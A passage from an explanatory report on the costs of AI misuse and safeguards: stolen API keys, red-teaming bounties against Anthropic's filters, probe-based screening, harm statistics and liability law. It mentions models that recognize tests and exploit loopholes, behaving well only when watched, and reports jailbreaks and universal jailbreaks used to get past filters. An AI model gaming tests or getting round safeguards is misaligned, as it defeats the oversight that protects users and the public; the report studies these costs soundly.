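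A provider that collects the bill earns revenue from the theft, which gives it less reason to impose a firm cap. But it can't count on collecting, since three developers who owe $82,000 may be unable to pay. Forgiving the debt costs the provider less than the billed amount, as long as its prices exceed its computing costs.

If the provider gave the computing away, it bears the loss from the start. The thief who used METR's key spent about $600,000 worth of credits over three weeks, which the model's developer had granted for free. METR had no bill to limit its spending and no way to set a cap on the key. Its staff did not notice the theft because they were used to heavy usage and strange error messages.

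In 2023, Google promised to cover a similar kind of theft. It would repay customers if thieves used their accounts to mine cryptocurrency, Weiss (2023) reports in *Google Cloud says it will reimburse customers up to $1 million*. The offer was open only to customers enrolled in the premium tier of Google's security service, so it worked much like insurance bundled with that service.

### Stolen access and banned content

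Some people want another person's account for uses that would get their own account banned. In October 2024 the journalist Brian Krebs reported on an experiment in which Permiso, a security company, left a key to an Amazon cloud account in public code and recorded what happened. Within minutes somebody found the key and began using it to run a sexual role-play chat service. The service made more than 75,000 successful requests in two days. Almost all were sexual, and some involved child sexual abuse. The operator used jailbreaks, prompts written to get a model to ignore its restrictions.

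A provider that notices such requests can shut down the account, but the account belongs to the victim, and the operator only needs another key. Kirk adds that stolen access makes it harder for investigators to trace crimes to the person responsible. In a case similar to Permiso's, GBHackers (2025) reports that Microsoft broke up an operation that had used stolen keys to produce harmful content such as deepfakes, fabricated images of real people.

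Protecting keys can therefore reduce harmful use as well as theft, though the effect on harm is probably modest. Unit 42 says many users of transfer stations are developers looking for cheap access. Someone who makes abusive images from a paid account in his own name will also pass any check designed to catch thieves.

### Flat fees and heavy users

Honest customers can also cost more than they pay. Imagine ten subscribers who each pay $20 a month. Eight use $5 of computing, one uses $40 and one uses $100. The firm takes in $200 and spends $180. If four of the light users decide a free plan is enough, revenue drops to $120 but costs drop only to $160. A $27 fee would cover the costs if everyone else stayed, but the remaining light users would be paying $27 for $5 of computing, and some of them would leave too.

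An offer at a single price appeals most to the people who are most expensive to serve, which economists call adverse selection. A flat fee also encourages each subscriber to use more, because they pay nothing extra for another answer or for leaving an agent running all night.

Charging by the token would remove both problems, but Sands thinks most consumers are comfortable only with a fixed monthly fee, perhaps with extra charges for very heavy use. Firms therefore tend to keep the fee and limit usage, and Tom's Hardware notes that flat-fee consumer plans have caps. In the example, capping each person at $40 of computing would cut the cost of serving all ten subscribers from $180 to $120 and affect only one of them.

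A subscriber who pays $20 for a plan and personally uses $100 of computing does nothing wrong if the plan allows it. If the firm loses money on him, it has either set the price too low or chosen to let light users subsidize him. Abuse involves deception or a broken agreement, such as inventing identities to collect more free trials, reselling an account against its terms, or running up a bill with no intention of paying it.

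A firm may not be able to tell abusers from heavy legitimate users by their computing costs alone, since a reseller with a dozen customers on one account can look like a single enthusiast. The firm needs to tell them apart because a higher price or a tighter cap can make an enthusiast profitable, but a higher price doesn't deter a thief using someone else's key.

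## What testing and safeguards cost

Caps and sign-up checks limit how much computing a person can take, but they don't stop a paying customer from asking for something dangerous. To prevent that, a firm has to find out what its product will do when people attack it, screen what they ask for, and deal with the cases that the screening gets wrong. It pays for testing once per release, for screening on every request, and for mistakes one incident at a time. On top of the answer itself, the average conversation costs

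*testing cost / number of conversations + screening cost + incident rate × cost per incident*

Only the testing cost per conversation falls automatically as a firm grows. If a round of testing costs $150,000, a firm that handles a billion conversations before its next release pays 0.015 cents per conversation. The example shop, with its 100,000 conversations a month, would pay 12.5 cents per conversation over a year, about six times what it costs to answer an ordinary question with Claude Fable 5.2. Total spending on screening and incidents rises with traffic.

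### Paying people to attack the product

Anthropic paid $150,000 in two red-teaming programs whose results it published in early 2025. Both tested Constitutional Classifiers, filters that Anthropic trains from a written list of permitted and forbidden topics. The filters check users' questions and the model's answers, and block material that would help someone make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

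*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes the larger program, which Anthropic ran with the bug-bounty company HackerOne. The organizers invited 405 of 800 applicants, and about 183 took an active part. Testers tried to get the model to answer ten forbidden questions and could earn up to $15,000 per report, depending on how many it answered. They submitted 113 reports, but none showed the model answering all ten questions with even half the detail that an unrestricted model gave.

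The program paid out $95,000 for an estimated 4,720 hours of work, or about $20 an hour (90% confidence interval: $13 to $29). A bounty pays for results, so many testers probably earned little beyond the $50 they got for each survey about their hours.

The other $55,000 went to the four winners of a week-long public challenge in February 2025. According to Anthropic's post on the research, *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), almost 14,000 people spent more than 10,000 hours on the challenge, so Anthropic paid less than $5.50 per hour of testing. A well-known AI company can get a lot of cheap help this way, but a shop that offered a prize for breaking its parcel-tracking bot probably couldn't.

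Later bounties were larger. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports top payments of $25,000 to $35,000 for breaking newer versions of the filters. Anthropic had been giving testers credit to spend on its models, but switched to a type of access that uses no credit, partly to prevent misuse. The researchers also excluded from their counts anyone whose requests rarely triggered the filter, because such people might have joined for some other purpose.

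These sums exclude staff time, which probably costs far more. Cunningham and colleagues' paper has 29 authors, all at Anthropic, though not all of them worked on it full time. One engineer earning $330,000 a year, the median for an Uber engineer, would make more than twice what the two 2025 programs paid out.

The bounties are a trivial expense for a company of Anthropic's present size. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, reports third-quarter revenue of $17.0 billion, or $150,000 about every 70 seconds. The company's revenue was far smaller when it paid those bounties.

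According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed ahead of its planned share sale, the company must balance its stockholders' financial interests with its public purpose and the interests of people its conduct affects, but this duty does not specify how much to spend on safety. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, argues that the company is downplaying its willingness to pay real costs for safety and trying to sound as much like a normal company as possible.

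### The computing a filter adds

A test result can add to the cost of every later request. Bengio and colleagues write that in 2025 several AI companies released models with extra safeguards because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons.

If the safeguard is itself a language model, it has to process every conversation too. A monitor as capable as the model it watches could double the cost, according to *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, Google DeepMind, 2026). Sharma and colleagues used smaller models as filters and estimated that these added 23.7% to the cost of running Claude.

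OpenAI reports in *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) that safety reasoning, in which a model works through a written policy before judging a piece of content, has used up to 16% of total computing in some recent launches. This is similar to Anthropic's figure, since a 23.7% increase over the original computing equals about 19% of the total. OpenAI does not name the launches or explain what it counts in the total. It says it often starts a launch with stricter policies and relatively heavy computing, then adjusts the policies as it learns about the risks, so the share of computing used for safety may be highest just after a release.

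Cunningham and colleagues made Anthropic's filter much cheaper by not running a second language model on most exchanges. Instead, a small calculation called a probe scores how likely each exchange is to be harmful, using internal numbers that Claude already computes while writing its answer. The probe therefore adds almost nothing to the cost of running Claude. In a month of real traffic, the probe passed about 5.5% of exchanges to a small language model, and the final decision combined both scores.

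The researchers compared four versions. They counted a serious failure when an attack got useful answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions.

| Version of the filter | Computing, compared with the earlier filter | Real queries refused | Serious failures per million attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier filter, checking questions and answers separately | 100% | 0.073% | 18.7 |
| One model checking both together | 150% | 0.038% | 8.9 |
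| Two models, the cheaper one first | 27.8% | 0.036% | 8.8 |
| Probe first, then a small model | 3.5% | 0.050% | 5.1 |

If the earlier filter added 23.7% to the cost of running Claude, 3.5% of that is an increase of 0.8%. This agrees with Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, which reports about 1% for traffic on Claude Opus 4.0. Google has found similar savings. Kramár and colleagues combined a probe with Gemini 2.5 Flash to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The combination cost about a fiftieth as much as Flash alone and did slightly better in their tests. Google now uses probes in Gemini.

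Probes are the cheapest kind of filter, but they require access to a model's internal activations, so only model providers and firms that run a model themselves can use them. Companies that pay for a model by the token have to rely on their provider's screening or pay for a separate model to check conversations.

### Customers refused by mistake

The version that human testers attacked in the first bounty program was hard to break partly because it blocked so many requests. Sharma and colleagues report that it would have refused about 44% of traffic on Claude's app. A consumer business could not operate with a refusal rate that high.

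The researchers then built a version that raised refusals by only 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000 conversations, or about 19 extra refusals. According to Anthropic's post on the research, the increase was not statistically significant. But this version blocked only chemical-weapons material, and blocking more topics makes it easier to block someone who has done nothing wrong. When the researchers applied the improved method to all four kinds of weapon, the false-positive rate was about 1.74%.

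Anthropic says that the 2026 filter's refusal rate of 0.05% is 87% lower than the original's, but the original's rate of 0.38% comes from a different measurement. Cunningham and colleagues put the original filter's rate at 0.073% in their own comparison, which makes the new rate only about a third lower. The new filter also refuses slightly more than the two versions before it. The big improvement was in how much computing the filter needs.

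The 0.05% figure comes from a shadow deployment, in which the filter runs on real conversations and records what it would have blocked without blocking anything. The figure includes any dangerous requests the filter correctly flagged, so the share of wrongful refusals is probably a little lower.

A low average refusal rate can still mean frequent refusals for a particular group. Sharma and colleagues found that their filter increased false positives more noticeably for chemistry questions, so a chemistry teacher would be wrongly refused more often than someone planning a holiday. Kramár and colleagues point out that defenders' requests look very similar to attackers', so security workers face the same problem with cyberattack filters. These customers may also be among those who value the product most.

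### Screening a million conversations

A deployer that can't use a probe can still screen conversations cheaply. OpenAI gives away two screening models that can apply any policy a deployer writes. Each takes the policy and a conversation as input, reasons about them and outputs a classification. OpenRouter, which sells access to many firms' models, listed the smaller one in April 2026 at $0.075 per million input tokens and $0.30 per million output tokens.

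Suppose the policy is 1,000 tokens long and an ordinary support conversation is 300 tokens, the top of the range Kale gave in *AI token freeloaders are coming for your customer support chatbot*. If the screening model writes 100 tokens for each verdict, a million conversations require 1.3 billion input tokens, which cost $97.50, and 100 million output tokens, which cost $30. The total is about $128.

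The shop's bot reads 1,280 tokens and writes 250 in each of those conversations, as in the earlier example. The table uses current full prices, with no discount for cached input.

| | Claude Fable 5.2 | Claude Haiku 5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Answering a million conversations | $20,240 | $253 |
| Screening them | $128 | $128 |
| Screening as a share of answering | 0.6% | 50% |

The same filter adds very little to the cost of running an expensive model but a lot to the cost of running a cheap one. A deployer that switches to a cheaper model will therefore spend a larger share of its budget on safeguards. If the screening model wrote 500 tokens for each verdict, the cost of screening would rise to $248, almost as much as the answers from Haiku cost.

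The amounts are still small. The example shop would take ten months to reach a million conversations, so screening would cost it about $13 a month. Computing costs are therefore a poor reason for a shop to go without a filter, though delay may be a better one. Gary Longsine, who runs the security company Intrinsic Security, told CIO.com that a second model could slow responses, though running the check while the answer is being generated would help.

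Cheap screening also makes mistakes. Maginative's *OpenAI Releases Open-Weight Safety Models That Rewrite Policy Rules on the Fly* reports that the larger of the two free models scored 46.3% on an OpenAI test, against 43.2% for GPT-5. The test is strict because a model must apply several policies correctly to the same text. A shop with a single short policy should see better results, but it won't know how much better until it checks some conversations by hand.

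### When a person has to look

Reading a flagged conversation, answering an appeal or calming an angry customer takes a person's time. Suppose each case takes five minutes and the worker costs $30 an hour, or $2.50 a case. If the filter flags 0.05% of conversations, as Anthropic's does, reviewing the 500 flagged in a million costs $1,250. That is ten times the cost of screening all million with the small model. At a rate of 0.38%, the review costs $9,500.

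Staffing is a bigger problem for a large consumer app. A service with 10 million conversations a day and a flag rate of 0.05% would have 5,000 cases a day to review. At five minutes each, that would take about 52 reviewers working eight-hour shifts. A flag rate of 0.38% would require almost 400. Anthropic's weapons filter covers a narrow set of subjects, and a filter that also covered scams, harassment and sexual images would probably flag more.

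Firms therefore have a strong reason to let software do most of the reviewing. In areas such as biology and self-harm, OpenAI first runs small, fast classifiers, then has a reasoning model examine what they flag. Anthropic's post on its 2025 challenge suggests that firms can also limit the work by investigating users who trigger the filter repeatedly, say fifty times, rather than those who get a single accidental refusal.

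A firm can also save the $2.50 by offering no appeal. The customer then has to rephrase the question, look elsewhere or give up. None of this appears in the firm's accounts unless the customer cancels.

### What a passed test leaves open

In the first bounty program, 183 active testers failed to break the filter. In the public challenge, nobody got through all eight questions in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two. One of them used a universal jailbreak, a single method that works on nearly every forbidden question. The challenge used different questions and was easier in one respect, because participants learned right away from an automatic grader whether an answer was detailed enough. Still, the first program's result did not guarantee that a similar setup would survive a week of public attacks.

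Sharma and colleagues' best results on safety and on cost came from different versions of the filter. Human testers spent thousands of hours on the version that refused 44% of traffic. The researchers tested the practical version mainly with about 10,000 automatically generated prompts. That version reduced the success rate of those attacks from 86% to 4.4%. This is a large improvement, but a buyer can learn less from it than from human testing about what a determined person could do.

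Test results also depend on who does the testing. In the bounty program for the two-model filter, nobody found a jailbreak that worked on all eight questions. Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge that experts outside the program found some, with substantial effort and automated tools. The bounty measured what its own participants could do with the time and money on offer.

Testers also found too few serious failures to rank the newer filters with much confidence. They found five in 569,000 attempts on the two-model filter and one in 198,000 on its successor. If the successor were no better, 198,000 attempts would produce about 1.7 failures on average, and one or none nearly half the time. There is much stronger evidence that the successor costs less than that it is harder to break.

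More testing may not settle such questions. Bengio and colleagues write that reliable testing before release has become harder because models now more often tell tests apart from real use and exploit loopholes in the tests. A model that behaves well only when it recognizes a test could pass and then behave badly with customers.

A perfect result would apply only to what the testers tried. Anthropic's programs were about weapons, so they don't show whether a product will make sexual images of a stranger or help a scammer write to pensioners. A shop that builds on a tested model gets some benefit from the provider's work without paying for it separately, but the provider has never seen the shop's instructions, documents or refund system. A weapons-knowledge test would not have caught the off-topic answers from Gap's bot.

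A filter can also fail because the deployer installed it badly. In Anthropic's first bounty program, one report looked like a universal jailbreak until the researchers traced it to a fault in the installation. Cunningham and colleagues warn that such faults can make even a perfect filter ineffective, and recommend testing the whole system. For a shop, that means testing its bot as customers will use it. Kale told CIO.com that most companies haven't put in basic monitoring against freeloaders because they never considered that people might abuse their support bots this way.

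Shared tools can reduce the cost. Maginative describes ROOST, a $27 million nonprofit that OpenAI, Google, Discord and Roblox formed to build safety software, sample policies and test data that smaller platforms can use. But someone still has to adapt the policy to the shop and try to break the bot. A hundred hours of testing by an engineer paid at Uber's median would cost about $16,500, more than 50 times the roughly $300 a year the shop would pay for Haiku 5.5 to answer its 1.2 million annual conversations.

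## How often consumer AI is used for harm

To estimate what misuse will cost, a deployer needs to know how many customers will use its product to hurt themselves or someone else. Testing can show that the product fails under attack, but not how many customers will misuse it. Some of the clearest figures come from OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025). It estimates that about 0.15% of the people who use ChatGPT in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. About 0.07% show possible signs of psychosis or mania, and 0.15% may have become unusually attached to the chatbot. These groups overlap, so the shares can't simply be added together. OpenAI warned that the estimates might change significantly as its methods improved.

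### A small share of a very large number

In a product with 500 million weekly users, 0.1% of users is 500,000 people a week. ChatGPT had more than 1 billion weekly users by September 2026, according to the Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*. If OpenAI's 2025 estimate of 0.15% still held, 1.5 million of them would show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent every week.

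The rate depends heavily on whether the firm counts messages or users. OpenAI found possible signs of psychosis or mania in 0.01% of messages but 0.07% of weekly users, because a single worrying message is enough to count a user for that week. The yearly total can't be calculated from the weekly figure alone. The 500,000 people counted each week could be the same people every time, or they could add up to 26 million different people over the year.

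ChatGPT has not necessarily harmed any of these 1.5 million people. Many would have had thoughts of suicide or self-harm anyway, and a good answer may help. In OpenAI's automated tests, the updated GPT-5 model behaved as the company wanted in 91% of hard conversations about suicide and self-harm. But OpenAI picked those conversations because models were likely to fail them, so the remaining 9% is not an estimate of how often ChatGPT fails these users.

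### Correcting a detected count

OpenAI finds these conversations with a detection system, which flags some harmless conversations and misses some dangerous ones. A firm can correct its count if it knows the system's precision, the share of flagged cases that are real, and its recall, the share of real cases that the system flags:

*real cases = flagged cases × precision / recall*

OpenAI compares detecting users in danger to screening for a disease that affects one person in 10,000. Suppose a product has a million users and 100 of them are in danger. A detector catches 90 of the 100 but also wrongly flags one in every thousand other users, or about 1,000 people. Only about 8% of the 1,090 flagged users are in danger, so a firm that published the raw count would overstate the number in danger about elevenfold. Dividing the 90 true cases by the detector's recall of 0.9 gives the correct total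 of 100.

When the behavior is rare, a small error in the detector's assumed false-alarm rate can change the estimate a lot. If the rate were 0.105% instead of 0.1%, about 1,050 of the 1,090 flags would be false. That would leave 40 real ones, and the corrected estimate would drop from 100 to 44.

A firm can measure precision by having people read a sample of flagged conversations. Recall is much harder to measure because the missed cases are in conversations nobody reviewed. In the example, reviewers would have to check about 100,000 unflagged users to find one missed case, so a firm may have to guess. If recall could be anywhere from 30% to 90%, then 90 confirmed cases imply between 100 and 300 real ones.

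For child sexual exploitation, an outside body has measured part of what companies' own counts of AI-generated files miss. According to *Generative AI (GAI)*, from the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), the US clearing house for reports of such exploitation, its staff labeled more than 158,000 reported images and videos as AI-generated between 2023 and 2025. The companies that reported such files had marked just over 11,000. If NCMEC's labels are right, the companies marked about 7%, and their reports contained about 14 times as many AI-generated files as they marked. This comparison covers only files the companies had already found and reported, so it can't show how many they never found.

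### What a count of bans measures

Anthropic banned 1.1 million accounts in the second half of 2024 (Anthropic, 2025). The number fell to 690,000 in the first half of 2025 (Anthropic, August 2025 update), then rose to 1.45 million in the second half of 2025 (Anthropic, January 2026 update) and 11.4 million in the first half of 2026 (Anthropic, 2026).

It is unlikely that Claude's users became eight times as badly behaved in six months. The number of bans depends on three things:

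*bans = accounts × share that break the rules × share of those that the firm catches*

The published total doesn't separate how common abuse is from the other factors that affect the count. The count also rises when detection improves or when a reseller opens thousands of accounts to collect free credit.

In August 2025 Anthropic described the bans as enforcement of its usage policy, but by January 2026 the description also covered its terms of service and its policy on supported regions. The total can therefore include a student who uses Claude for her essays in an unsupported country as well as an extortionist. The wider wording may help explain why the count doubled in late 2025, but not the eightfold rise afterward, when the wording stayed the same.

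Ranking firms by how many accounts they ban can put them in the wrong order. A firm that catches 90% of its 1,000 abusers bans 900 accounts, while a firm that catches 5% of its 10,000 abusers bans 500 and looks safer. Firms also detect little of the harm they don't look for. Khaleej Times' *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* describes a period when OpenAI's investigators searched for fraud, foreign influence and child exploitation, but not for signs of self-harm or distress. Staffing limits detection too. The Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group of reviewers who can't keep up.

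Some bans are mistakes. Users appealed 398,000 of Anthropic's 11.4 million bans and won 42,000 of those appeals, or 10.6%, up from about 4% in late 2024. If unappealed bans were wrong just as often, Anthropic would have wrongly closed 1.2 million accounts. The true number is probably well below that because people with a good case have more reason to appeal, although some of them may have opened a new account instead.

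*67% of Banned Accounts Used AI for Cyberattacks, Says Anthropic* (Jengar, 2026) takes its headline figure from 560 of the 832 banned accounts that Anthropic analyzed from the year to March 2026. Anthropic banned 1.45 million accounts in the second half of 2025. The 832 seem unlikely to be a random sample of banned accounts, so the 67% probably applies only to the accounts Anthropic chose to study.

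The companies' threat reports are collections of cases. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) reports that the company disrupted more than 40 networks between February 2024 and October 2025. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) covers two groups of banned accounts, whose posts mostly got little or no engagement, but doesn't give the total number of accounts. Google Threat Intelligence Group's report on stolen keys is also based on individual cases. These reports are useful for learning what kinds of misuse occur and how much one person can do. For example, The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* describes a single subscriber who used Claude as the engineering workforce for a surveillance platform.

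### Reports of child abuse material

US law requires companies to report suspected child sexual abuse material to NCMEC once they become aware of it, so a company that searches harder files more reports. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* lists 126,597 reports for January to June 2026, while Anthropic filed 15,079. ChatGPT has many more users than Claude, so the roughly eightfold difference doesn't measure their relative danger. OpenAI's total also isn't a count of offenders, because it includes follow-up reports and may include multiple reports about the same user or file.

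Most of Anthropic's reports (12,614) came from hash matching, which compares a file's digital fingerprint with those of known abuse images. Hash matching can't recognize a new image, so Anthropic also uses a classifier, which produced 2,018 reports.

The worst misreading of these figures came from NCMEC's reporting form, which has a single box marked "Generative AI". Companies ticked it on 485,000 reports in the first half of 2025, compared with 67,000 in all of 2024, and The New York Times reported a flood of AI-made abuse images. But Pfefferkorn's *Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics* explains that 380,000 of the reports came from Amazon and that none of those involved AI-generated material. Amazon had scanned the data it used to train its models and found apparent matches with known images of real victims. It had set the scan to catch too much rather than too little, so many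 matches were false.

The misunderstanding lasted six months, until Bloomberg investigated. In Bloomberg's story, *Amazon found ‘high volume’ of child sex abuse material* (The Star, 2026), the head of NCMEC's tip line called Amazon's volume "really an outlier".

In 2025, NCMEC received 1.5 million AI-related reports, more than 1.1 million of them from Amazon. Just over 182,000 of the AI-related reports involved people possessing, making or trying to make AI-generated abuse material, according to NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report*. That is about 12% of the AI-related total and less than 1% of the 21.3 million reports of all kinds. The true number may be higher, because another 133,000 reports lacked information about how AI was used. More than half the reports from several companies, including xAI and Character Technologies, lacked enough detail to determine where the offense took place, though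 xAI's reports had improved by early 2026.

| Published figure | What it counts | Denominator | How the cases came to light | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15% (OpenAI, October 2025) | Users with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent | Users active that week | OpenAI's detection system | People who give no explicit sign |
| 11.4 million (Anthropic, first half of 2026) | Banned accounts | None | Anthropic's monitoring | Abusers it didn't catch |
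| 126,597 (OpenAI, first half of 2026) | Reports to NCMEC | None | OpenAI's checks on its own platforms | Material it didn't identify |
| 15,079 (Anthropic, first half of 2026) | Reports to NCMEC | None | Mostly hash matching | New images the classifier fails to recognize |
| 182,000 (NCMEC, 2025) | Reports of people possessing, making or trying to make AI abuse material | 21.3 million reports of all kinds | Reports from companies and the public | Anything nobody reported |

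### Frequency and severity

In June 2025 OpenAI banned a ChatGPT account that its automated system had flagged and human reviewers had examined. O'Leary (2026), an OpenAI vice president, told the Canadian government that the company did not alert the police because it had not seen credible and imminent planning of violence. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026) reported that, according to Canadian police, the account's owner killed eight people and injured about 25 in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, about eight months later. OpenAI then discovered that she had used a second account. A count of bans would include her first account once, like any other banned account.

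Common misuse usually costs a firm little per event, as with the $8 trials that Stripe blocked, while rare misuse can cost a life. An estimate of the total therefore has to treat each kind separately:

*expected harm = (rate of A × harm per A) + (rate of B × harm per B) + …*

Suppose that in one year, 100,000 of a product's 10 million users each do $1 of harm, and one user causes a death, valued here at $10 million for illustration. The small incidents add up to $100,000, so the death accounts for 99% of the harm despite being one of 100,001 incidents. A filter that halved the small incidents would cut the rate of misuse from 1% to 0.5% but reduce the total harm by only about 0.5%. A second death would nearly double the harm without visibly changing the rate.

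A firm can't learn the rate of rare harms from a short history. If one happens every ten years on average, about nine years in ten will pass without any. Statisticians use the rule of thumb that if something has not happened in *n* cases, its true rate could still be as high as 3/*n*, with 95% confidence. A product that caused no deaths among its first million users could still cause as many as 3,000 among a billion users.

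OpenAI has begun to publish a count of some of its most serious cases. It made over 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter of 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026), but did not break the number down. Rijo (2026) points out in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* that the company also gave no baseline. OpenAI has loosened its criteria for referrals since the 2025 ban, and O’Leary wrote that it would now refer that account. Referrals could therefore rise even if users made no more threats.

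### Measurement from outside the firms

Outsiders can't read users' private conversations, but they can test chatbots with conversations of their own. The Youth AI Safety Institute, part of the nonprofit Common Sense Media, tested more than 4,000 prompts before and after OpenAI launched a teen version of ChatGPT in August 2026. After the launch, ChatGPT failed to refer a teenager in crisis to help in more than one in four cases where it should have. The testers also discussed suicide, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen new accounts linked to a parent's, and no parent received an alert.

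OpenAI replied that alerts can take hours to start working after a parent links an account, so most of the tests may have ended too early, according to a Reuters report relayed by the Chinese site ifeng. Common Sense Media answered that some accounts had been linked for long enough and still produced no timely alert. The institute takes money from philanthropists and the industry, including makers of products it tests. Its testers wrote the dangerous conversations, so they knew how many there were and could calculate a failure rate, but they couldn't find out how many real teenagers have such conversations.

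Other outside counts start from harm that has already come to light. The Internet Watch Foundation detected more than 8,000 reports of AI-generated child abuse material in the first half of 2025, up 14% from the previous year, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Launches ‘Child Safety Blueprint’ Amid Surge in AI-Generated Abuse*. This count is not directly comparable with NCMEC's, but it suggests far slower growth than NCMEC's 485,000 ticked boxes did in the same six months. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1375* covers the Tumbler Ridge case. Such a database can help a firm imagine what might go wrong, but it can't be used to calculate how often harm occurs because it doesn't record total use.

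Firms have reasons both to publish figures on abuse and to withhold them. The EU's Digital Services Act requires periodic reports on content moderation, as OpenAI acknowledges in its filing. A firm may also want to show regulators and parents that it looks for abuse. But a high count can make a careful firm look dangerous, as happened to Amazon, and a record of what a firm knew can hurt it in court. *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (Bond, 2026) reports allegations that OpenAI's global affairs team overruled recommendations to alert police about the Tumbler Ridge suspect. OpenAI denies the allegations.

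Outsiders can't correct counts of harmful use for missed cases unless companies publish their detection rates, though publishing them could also help abusers learn what gets past the filters. When the teen version of ChatGPT launched, the Youth AI Safety Institute's *What we still need to know about the new ChatGPT for Teens* listed what OpenAI had not disclosed, including how well it detects teenagers who give a false age and how often its systems fail to send an alert.

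## Lawsuits, fines and liability rules

A count of dangerous conversations doesn't tell a deployer what they will cost. Most people who come to harm never make a claim, and some claims fail. For any one kind of harm, the firm can estimate its cost as

*expected liability = probability of harm × chance of a claim × chance that it succeeds × damages + defense costs*

Damages here include settlements and sums a court orders the firm to pay. The firm pays its own lawyers whether it wins or loses.

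Suppose a product injures 1,000 people a year and does $100,000 of harm to each, or $100 million in total. If 2% of them make a claim and half of the claims succeed in full, the firm pays ten people a total of $1 million, or 1% of the harm. If each claim costs $40,000 to defend, the 20 claims add $800,000 in defense costs.

| Chance of a claim | Damages paid | Share borne | Defense costs | Most the firm would spend to prevent one injury |
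|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | $1 million | 1% | $0.8 million | $1,800 |
| 10% | $5 million | 5% | $4 million | $9,000 |
| 50% | $25 million | 25% | $20 million | $45,000 |

In every row of the table, preventing an injury is worth $100,000 to society as a whole. The image filter in the opening example paid for itself only if the firm bore more than 20% of the harm. If half of all claims succeed, more than 40% of victims would have to file a claim for the filter to pay for itself. If the firm also has defense costs in the same proportion as in the table, that threshold falls to about 22%, which is still a lot to expect when many victims never find the image.

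Higher damages could make up for the missing claims. Polinsky and Shavell (1998), in *Punitive Damages*, propose setting damages at the harm divided by the chance that the injurer has to pay. In the table's first row that chance is 1%, so each successful claimant would receive $10 million for $100,000 of harm. American courts are unlikely to go that far. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the US Supreme Court held that few punitive awards will satisfy the Constitution if they are much more than nine times the compensation.

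### Negligence and strict liability

Under a negligence rule, a firm pays only if it failed to take reasonable care. The US appeals judge Learned Hand gave a formula for this in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947). A barge had broken loose in New York harbor and sunk while the employee who should have been aboard had been away for 21 hours. Hand called the burden of a precaution *B*, the probability of an accident *P* and the resulting loss *L*. An owner who skips the precaution is negligent if

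*B < P × L*

The image filter costs $100,000 and prevents $500,000 of expected harm, so a firm that left it out would be negligent under Hand's test. The test includes all the harm, even harm to strangers, so it would give the firm the right incentive if every victim sued and every court estimated the costs and harm correctly. But a victim has to show which filters were available, how well they worked and how many innocent requests they would have refused, and the firm holds most of that evidence.

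Under strict liability, the firm pays for the harm its product causes no matter how careful it was. Shavell (1980), in *Strict Liability versus Negligence*, showed that strict liability and negligence can make firms equally careful but lead to different amounts of the risky activity. Suppose the image tool earns $300,000 a year before the cost of the filter. Under a negligence rule, the firm buys the filter, owes nothing for the remaining $500,000 of harm and keeps $200,000. Under strict liability, it would also owe the $500,000 and lose $300,000, so it would redesign the tool or withdraw it. That is the better outcome unless customers value the tool at far more than they pay for it.

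Shavell also showed that strict liability gives victims who expect full compensation less reason to be careful. This matters for a traveler who could check a chatbot's answer against the airline's website, but hardly at all for a woman whose photograph a stranger feeds into an image editor, because she can do little to prevent it.

Guido Calabresi argued in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970) that the law should minimize the combined cost of accidents and of avoiding them. One way is to put the loss on the "cheapest cost avoider", the party that can prevent it at the lowest cost. A shop can correct its bot's account of the refund policy more cheaply than the model provider can, but the provider can screen for weapons advice more cheaply than thousands of shops can. A man who makes an abusive image could avoid the harm at no cost by not making it, but a rule aimed at him does little if he is anonymous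 or has no money, whereas the firm that runs the image editor can block thousands of such users at once.

Calabresi and Melamed (1972) argued in *Property Rules, Liability Rules, and Inalienability* that when a court can't tell which party could avoid a harm at the lowest cost, it should put the cost of the harm on whoever can most easily pay that party to act. A deployer and its model provider already have a contract, so either could pay the other to add a safeguard, but the woman in the photograph has no contract with either.

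### From a bereavement fare to wrongful death

*Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), decided by a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia, is among the earliest rulings on a company chatbot. Jake Moffatt was booking a flight after his grandmother's death when the airline's chatbot told him he could claim a reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of buying a ticket. Air Canada did not accept claims after travel. The airline argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. Tribunal member Christopher Rivers rejected this, found the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation and ordered it to pay C$812.02, including interest and fees. Air Canada could easily have spent more than that preparing its defense. Because the tribunal is cheap to use and does not require a lawyer, people are more likely to bring claims over small losses.

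The cases about deaths are harder to win and involve far larger sums. In October 2024, Megan Garcia of Florida sued Character Technologies, which runs Character.AI, an app on which people talk to invented characters. Her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, had died by suicide after long and intimate conversations with some of them. Garcia also sued Google and the two founders of Character Technologies, according to Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy*.

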